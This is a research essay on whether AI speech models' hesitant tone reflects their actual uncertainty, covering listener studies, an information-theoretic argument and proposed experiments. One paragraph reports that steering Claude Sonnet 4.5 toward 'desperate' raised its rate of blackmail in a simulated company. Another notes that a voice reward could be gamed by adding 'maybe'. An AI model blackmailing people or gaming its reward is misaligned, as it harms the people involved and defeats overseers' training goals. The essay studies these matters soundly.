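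One possible reason is that a short "um" is normal when someone is trying to name an object, and seems less like ignorance than an "um" before a date. The experiment wasn't designed to test this. The two groups had only 30 and 26 people, and the agent's hesitations didn't depend on how hard an object was to name. Participants also got no feedback on their choices, so the ratings measure how competent the agent seemed, not how accurately it described objects.

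### Do listeners make better decisions?

A doubtful tone helps listeners only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 30 wrong, and sounds doubtful on 40. If 24 of the wrong answers sound doubtful, a listener can catch them by checking only the 40 doubtful answers. If the doubtful tone is random, checking those 40 will catch about 12 errors. The listener might rate the doubtful answers as equally hesitant in both cases, so ratings of how confident a voice sounds can't show whether a doubtful tone is useful or random.

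Two experiments from 2024 measured decisions. In *From Delays to Densities* (2024), Stokes, Sanker and colleagues asked people to decide whether to salt a road after receiving a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Salting cost $1,000 of a fictional budget, and an untreated road that froze cost $3,000. If the probability of freezing is $p$, salting pays when

$$3000\,p > 1000, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

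so the researchers could check whether each decision was rational.

In their second experiment, 128 people each heard one of five spoken forecasts. Two used plain wording, with either normal or hesitant delivery. The other three added hedges such as "might", with normal delivery, hesitant delivery, or hesitant delivery and the intonation of a question. For the hesitant versions, the researchers added a 0.2-second pause before each number, slowed down the numbers and hedges, and lowered their pitch by 5%. None of these variations measurably changed people's decisions, their confidence in those decisions or their trust in the forecast.

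In pilot tests, listeners had noticed the differences. Question intonation made a forecast seem least definite, followed by the delays and then by changes in average pitch. So a tone can sound uncertain without affecting what people do. But with only about 26 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Lowering the pitch may also have counteracted the pauses, since Kirkland's listeners heard low pitch as confident. A more basic limitation is that the forecasts gave the likely temperature range in numbers, so listeners didn't need the tone to judge the uncertainty, whereas someone who hears only "1869" has no such range.

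The follow-up, *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), compared six synthetic voices with a written forecast and a chart. All six voices used the same hedged wording, pauses and slowing, so the study did not compare hesitant speech with firm speech. Each of the 218 participants received only one kind of forecast. Listeners made similar decisions and reported similar trust whichever voice they heard. When the voice was one standard deviation higher in pitch, they were two points more confident in their own decisions, on a scale from 50 to 100. With only six voices, something other than pitch could have caused this difference.

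Whether people heard or read the forecast mattered more than which voice they heard. Those who heard it made fewer rational decisions than those who read the same words, but were slightly more confident in them (85.5 compared with 82.4). Speech would therefore have looked better than text if the study had measured only confidence.

The experiment in *What's the Difference?* (November 2026) could be adapted to test tone directly. People read a description of symptoms, choose a diagnosis and rate their confidence. They then hear an AI recommendation that agrees or disagrees with them, and choose again. The experiment compares a human-like voice with a machine-like one, but researchers could instead compare firm and hesitant versions of the same recommendation. One group of participants would hear the hesitant version more often when the recommendation is wrong, while a second group would not.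 If tone helps people judge answers, the first group should learn to reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones.

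## Whether a model's tone of voice tracks its uncertainty

No published study seems to have compared a speech model's delivery with its semantic uncertainty. Nine searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web found plenty of work on each topic, but none that connected them. The searches weren't exhaustive, and a company may have run such an experiment without publishing it.

The closest studies cover either uncertainty or tone of voice, but not both. Kuan and colleagues measured the uncertainty of models that take in audio, as did Grace and Wang, but those models answered in text. Kuli changed how Moshi sounded by adding vectors that represented emotions, not doubt. Work on how language models express uncertainty has mostly concerned words and numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) sorts 53 papers published since 2022 into those two categories.

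Without direct evidence, we can still ask what each possible answer predicts, and which answers a system's design rules out.

### What could lie behind a doubtful "1869"

If a model's tone isn't coupled to its uncertainty, its pauses and pitch are unrelated to how sure it is. The model might hesitate at random, or before every answer because a developer asked for it to sound thoughtful.

Tone could also correlate with uncertainty only because of the words. An unsure reply model might write "I think it was 1869", which the voice model reads tentatively because people do. Hard questions also tend to have rarer answers, and a voice may slow down on an unfamiliar name. A researcher who compared tone with semantic entropy would find a correlation, but it would disappear when the words were identical. The correlation would probably be weak, since text models' hedges reflect their confidence poorly.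 Liu and Cohan found that larger models used hedging phrases more consistently across tasks but didn't separate levels of confidence any better.

With direct coupling, the same words sound more tentative when the model is less certain of them.

Imitation could also look very much like direct coupling, because a model trained on human speech may hesitate where people do, whatever its own confidence. Most people would have to think before saying when the composer Hector Berlioz died, so the model might pause before "1869" even if it gives that answer every time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites results suggesting that the confidence models express in text similarly imitates the language of their training data and doesn't truly reflect their uncertainty.

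| Explanation | Ordinary replies | Same words, questions equally hard for people | Uncertainty state changed, words forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupling | Tone unrelated to uncertainty | No difference | No specific change |
| Link through the words | More doubtful when unsure | No difference | No specific change |
| Hesitation copied from people | More doubtful where people hesitate | No difference | No specific change |
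| Direct coupling | More doubtful when unsure | More doubtful when unsure | Voice becomes more or less doubtful |

These explanations can combine, since a model could learn direct coupling by imitating people. They predict different tones only when a question is easy for people but hard for the model, or the reverse. For example, someone who watched last night's match can give the score at once, while a model without access to the news has to guess.

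### What a text-only handoff rules out

For one common design, we can answer the question without an experiment. Let $U$ be the reply model's uncertainty, $T$ the text it writes and $P$ the delivery. The conditional mutual information

$$I(P;U \mid T) = H(U \mid T) - H(U \mid T, P)$$

measures how much the delivery adds for someone who has already read the transcript. The first term is what the reader still doesn't know about $U$, and the second is what remains unknown after hearing the voice. If the delivery adds nothing, the two are equal and the difference is zero.

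Suppose the voice model receives only the text, some fixed settings $c$ and random numbers $\varepsilon$ that have no connection with $U$:

$$P = f(T, c, \varepsilon)$$

Now take two runs in which the reply model writes "1869", once with a probability of 99% and once with 40%. The voice model gets exactly the same input both times. Random sampling may make the two recordings sound different, but a hesitant delivery is just as likely after the first run as after the second. Therefore

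$$p(P \mid T, U) = p(P \mid T), \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(P;U \mid T) = 0.$$

This holds however large or expressive the voice model is. The voice is still some guide to uncertainty, because a tentative reading of "I think" goes with a less certain answer, but someone with the transcript would learn nothing more about the model's uncertainty from the audio.

The argument holds even for one text-to-speech system whose delivery depends directly on a language model's probabilities. *Investigating the Utility of Surprisal from Large Language Models for Speech Synthesis* (2023) trained this system with the surprisal of each word as an extra input. Surprisal is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives the word in its context. A separate model computes these probabilities from the finished text, so they contain no information that isn't already in $T$.

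A written style instruction, $S$, relaxes the limit. The voice can then convey as much about the uncertainty as the instruction does, but no more:

$$I(P;U \mid T) \le I(S;U \mid T)$$

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, under which processing a message can't add information about its source. Suppose an assistant says "1869" equally often when it is sure and when it is unsure. Its reply model generates an instruction that specifies a hesitant voice in 80% of the unsure cases and 20% of the sure ones. The instruction carries 0.28 bits about the assistant's certainty, out of a possible 1 bit. If the voice model follows the instruction 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the delivery carries 0.17 bits.

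How much of the intended emotion comes through in the speech depends on the voice model. *EmoOmni* (2026) gave several voice models the same text and instructions from one reply model, and their speech scored noticeably differently on emotion. The scores closely tracked how well each voice model followed instructions in general.

Replacing the instruction with hidden states, $Z$, changes the inequality to $I(P;U \mid T) \le I(Z;U \mid T)$. The state from which the model picks the date contains the probabilities of the alternatives, so the right-hand side can be as large as all the uncertainty that the text leaves open, and the inequality no longer rules anything out. A shared network such as Moshi avoids the first limit for the same reason, since its delivery depends on the state that produced the words and not on the words alone. In both cases the information is available, but the delivery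 may not reflect it.

The text-only argument can be weaker in real systems because many voice models also see the conversation. The voice could hesitate after the kinds of questions people find hard, and the reply model will often be unsure about the same questions. Then $I(P;U \mid T)$ can be above zero, although $I(P;U \mid T, Q)$, which also conditions on the question $Q$, is still zero. The rival explanation could therefore produce an apparent link even in a system that never passes on any internal state.

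Timing can also convey uncertainty. If a reply model reasons for longer when it is unsure, its text arrives later, and the pause before "1869" gives the listener information that isn't in the transcript. The argument therefore holds only if $T$ includes when each word arrived. In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, the first remark follows every question, so it doesn't indicate difficulty, but a listener who hears three remarks can infer that the question needed some reasoning.

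### Hesitation sounds in commercial voices

In August 2026, the journalist Becca Caddy counted more than 100 filler words and conversational sounds in about 20 minutes of conversation with ChatGPT's new voice (TechRadar, *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*). She also noted pauses in the middle of thoughts and pitch that often rose at the end of a sentence. Several of these features make people sound unsure.

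The habits differed by voice. Maple said "hmmm" 20 times in about five minutes. Vale said it less often, but drew out words like "sure" and "right" and constantly raised its pitch, especially in questions. Arbor made far fewer noises but paused in odd places. If the sounds came from doubt about the answers, changing the voice shouldn't change them much. Caddy held a different conversation with each voice, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. But she talked partly about her priorities and the week ahead, which gave the model few facts to be unsure about.

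According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new models use phrases such as "mhmm" and "yeah" to show that they are paying attention. They can also keep talking while a stronger text model searches or reasons in the background. OpenAI had people compare the voice with its predecessor in five-to-ten-minute conversations and judge turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. None of these measures would distinguish a "hmm" before a wrong answer from one before a right answer. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports safety tests on subjects such as emotional reliance, but no test that compares delivery with confidence.

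OpenAI also lets developers set the voice's style through the system prompt, so a company could presumably ask for a hesitant or brisk tone without changing the information stored in the model.

Delays are even harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), an update in October 2026 gave the voice more short phrases for telling users it is searching. The model may search because it lacks the answer, but searching often lets it give a better-supported one. A user who hears "1869" after a long wait might therefore have more reason to trust it than if it had come at once, even though people usually trust a delayed answer less.

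Other software can add hesitation without involving the language model. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026) and *SpokenUS* (2026) both concern simulated users, programs that play the customer so that developers can test a voice agent. In one of its conditions, *Prompts versus Rules* inserts disfluencies into recorded replies by rule. *SpokenUS* draws filled pauses from a fixed list and makes a disfluency more likely in a longer utterance, so the result may sound human, but the rate depends on length rather than doubt. It calculates this likelihood with a constant of 0.9453, based on recorded customer-service calls. If that constant is the chance that each word passes without a disfluency, a five-word utterance has a 25% chance of containing one and a 20-word utterance has a 68% chance.

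A "hmm" signals doubt only if it comes more often before answers the model is unsure of than before others, however natural it sounds. The distribution of these sounds across replies offers a weaker clue. *Prompts versus Rules* divides the variance of the number of disfluencies per turn by its mean. Ten replies with one "um" each give a ratio of 0, while ten "ums" split evenly between two of the ten replies give a ratio of 4. Random placement at a constant rate gives about 1. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the sounds are decoration, and a higher ratio would suggest that something triggers them. But the trigger could be the length of the reply, since the rule in *SpokenUS* would put more disfluencies in longer replies.

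### Making the voice follow the model's confidence

The searches also found no system whose developers had trained or steered its delivery to match its confidence, although most of the parts needed to build one exist. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) did something similar with words in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. They found that a chatbot's expressions of doubt didn't match its errors, but that a separate predictor could estimate fairly well whether an answer was correct. They used this estimate to choose among special tokens for different levels of confidence, which guided the wording of the reply. In a voice system, the same estimate could select a speaking instruction instead.

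Earlier studies also controlled how doubtful a synthetic voice sounded. In *Synthesising Uncertainty*, Székely, Mendelson and Gustafson (2017) built a voice entirely from spontaneous conversation and tested how vocal effort and added disfluencies affected how uncertain it sounded. Kirkland and colleagues later tested the effects of fillers, pitch and speaking rate. In both studies, the researchers chose how doubtful the voice should sound, so its tone was not connected to a model's knowledge.

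The missing piece is a scale that relates the two. Tao and colleagues made one for hedging words. They asked five people to rate each of 10,000 sentences for confidence, from 0 to 100, filtered out unreliable ratings, and trained a small model to predict the rest. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly. Researchers could collect similar ratings for recordings in which the words never change but the delivery does. If $g(P)$ is how confident a delivery sounds to listeners and $c$ is the model's confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1, they could then train the voice with the reward

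$$-\left(g(P) - c\right)^2$$

which is highest when the voice sounds exactly as sure as the model is. If the model's samples favour 1869 only 60% of the time, a delivery that listeners rate at 0.95 would lose 0.12, and one they rate at 0.65 would lose almost nothing. Training would have to keep the words fixed, or the model could earn the reward by adding "maybe".

A prompt would be much easier to try. Liu and colleagues wrote a prompt for text models that allows filler words only if they match the model's "actual confidence level", and it could be added directly to a voice model's system prompt. However, it relies on the model to judge its own confidence and adjust its voice to match, and the pitch of Fish Audio S2 didn't respond to Vigneaux and Cole's "[very uncertain]" tag.

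Emotion is a partial precedent for an internal state that affects behaviour without a prompt. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reviews work in which researchers at Anthropic found 171 representations of emotion concepts in the text model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening the representation of "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%. Steering the other way reduced it to zero. These experiments concerned what the model wrote and did. If a text-to-speech system read the replies aloud, the desperation could affect the voice only through the words.

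In a model that generates its own speech, such a state could affect the voice more directly. Kuli's sad vector made Moshi sound sad with the words held fixed, and *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) studies emotion control through individual neurons. But controlling a voice this way doesn't show that the voice follows the state without intervention.

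### An experiment that could settle the question

Testing whether tone tracks uncertainty first requires a set of questions with the same answer. For example, the Suez Canal opened in 1869, Mohandas Gandhi was born in 1869 and Berlioz died in 1869. A model will probably be surer of some of these dates than others, but it can answer each question with the same words, "In 1869". *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (2011) uses this approach with people, comparing identical words spoken with different degrees of certainty, and distinguishes how certain speakers are from how certain they sound. An experiment on a model needs to measure both, because a pause that software can detect may not change how certain the model sounds to a listener.

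To measure the model's uncertainty, researchers would sample ten or more answers to each question and calculate their semantic entropy. They could also ask the model how sure it is, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does by showing a model its earlier answer and having it choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". To assess the tone of voice, they would measure the delay before the answer, the pauses within it, the speaking rate and the pitch, especially at the end. Counting fillers wouldn't be enough. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* warns that filler counts miss gradual changes in prosody and can be unreliable when they come from automatic transcripts.

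The analysis could follow Goupil and Aucouturier's:

$$P = \beta_1 U + \beta_2 D + \beta_3 C + \dots$$

where $D$ is how long people hesitate over the same question and $C$ is whether the model's answer is correct. A clear effect of $U$ would favour direct coupling, and an effect of $D$ alone would favour imitation. The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a pitch difference as small as the 0.09 standard deviations in Goupil and Aucouturier's recordings, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

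$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.09^2} \approx 1{,}900$$

recordings in each group, and more if many of them answered the same question.

Statistical control for $D$ will never be perfect, because human difficulty and model difficulty overlap so much, so it would be better to create the uncertainty. Researchers could invent 200 canals and teach their opening dates, in text only, to two copies of the same speech model. The first copy would read consistent dates for canals 1 to 100. For canals 101 to 200, it would read the main date in six sentences out of ten and a different date in the other four. The second copy would get the reverse. Each canal would then be easy for one copy and hard for the other, but both would usually give the same date. No person has ever hesitated over these canals, so imitation predicts no difference between the copies. Direct coupling predicts that each copy will sound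 less sure about the canals for which it read conflicting dates.

If such a difference appeared, researchers could look for the state behind it by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the residual stream just before the answer, with separate topics for training and testing. They would then subtract the average certain state from the average uncertain one and add the difference to runs in which the model is certain. For Moshi, they could follow the method of Kuli's experiment, including forced text. In that experiment, spreading the vector over several layers worked better than concentrating it. The reverse test matters more, because steering can produce effects that never occur in normal use. Removing the difference from uncertain runs should make the voice as firm as in certain ones.

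If Moshi would most likely say "1859" and the researcher forces the text "1869", Moshi's state may reflect a conflict with the forced word rather than uncertainty between the two dates. The researcher should therefore force the answer Moshi would most likely give. The padding tokens in Moshi's text stream also help set its pauses, so a script that fixes every token would fix much of the timing too. The researcher should force only the words and let Moshi generate the padding. Moshi also writes years digit by digit, so uncertainty between 1859 and 1869, which differ only in the third digit, may arise too late to affect the start of the answer. One-word answers would work better, such as "Vienna", which answers both "What is the capital of Austria?" and "Where did Vivaldi die?"

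Researchers could test a handoff between two models more directly with Qwen2.5-Omni. Its voice model receives hidden states along with the text, so they could keep the text and conversation the same and swap in only the states from a less certain run. Those states would also reflect the topic, which might affect the voice too. For example, a question about a composer's death might call for a sadder voice than one about a canal's opening. If the voice tracks uncertainty, swapping states between an easy and a hard question should change it more than swapping them between two easy questions whose topics differ by a similar amount.

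Several other influences on tone could be mistaken for doubt even when the words match. *Investigating the Utility of Surprisal from Large Language Models for Speech Synthesis* notes that listeners tend to hear unlikely words as prominent. A model might therefore raise its pitch on a surprising date for emphasis, not because it is uncertain. People also hedge to be polite or because a mistake would have serious consequences, according to research that Ulmer and colleagues review. A model that has learned these habits might sound tentative about a medical dose even when its uncertainty is low. The questions should therefore be similar in subject and seriousness, and a single neutral voice should read them all, so that the model has no doubtful tone to copy.

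In commercial systems, the timing of speech can also change for technical reasons. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that when packets of audio arrive late, the connection can stretch the sound slightly to avoid a gap and then speed it up to catch up. A drawn-out "eighteen" could therefore come from a poor network. Delays also depend on server load and on how long the background model takes, which the voice model can hide only briefly. With an open model, researchers can avoid these problems by measuring the audio before it leaves the computer. With ChatGPT, they could ask the same questions many times in random order, but they still couldn't examine the internal state that might explain a difference.
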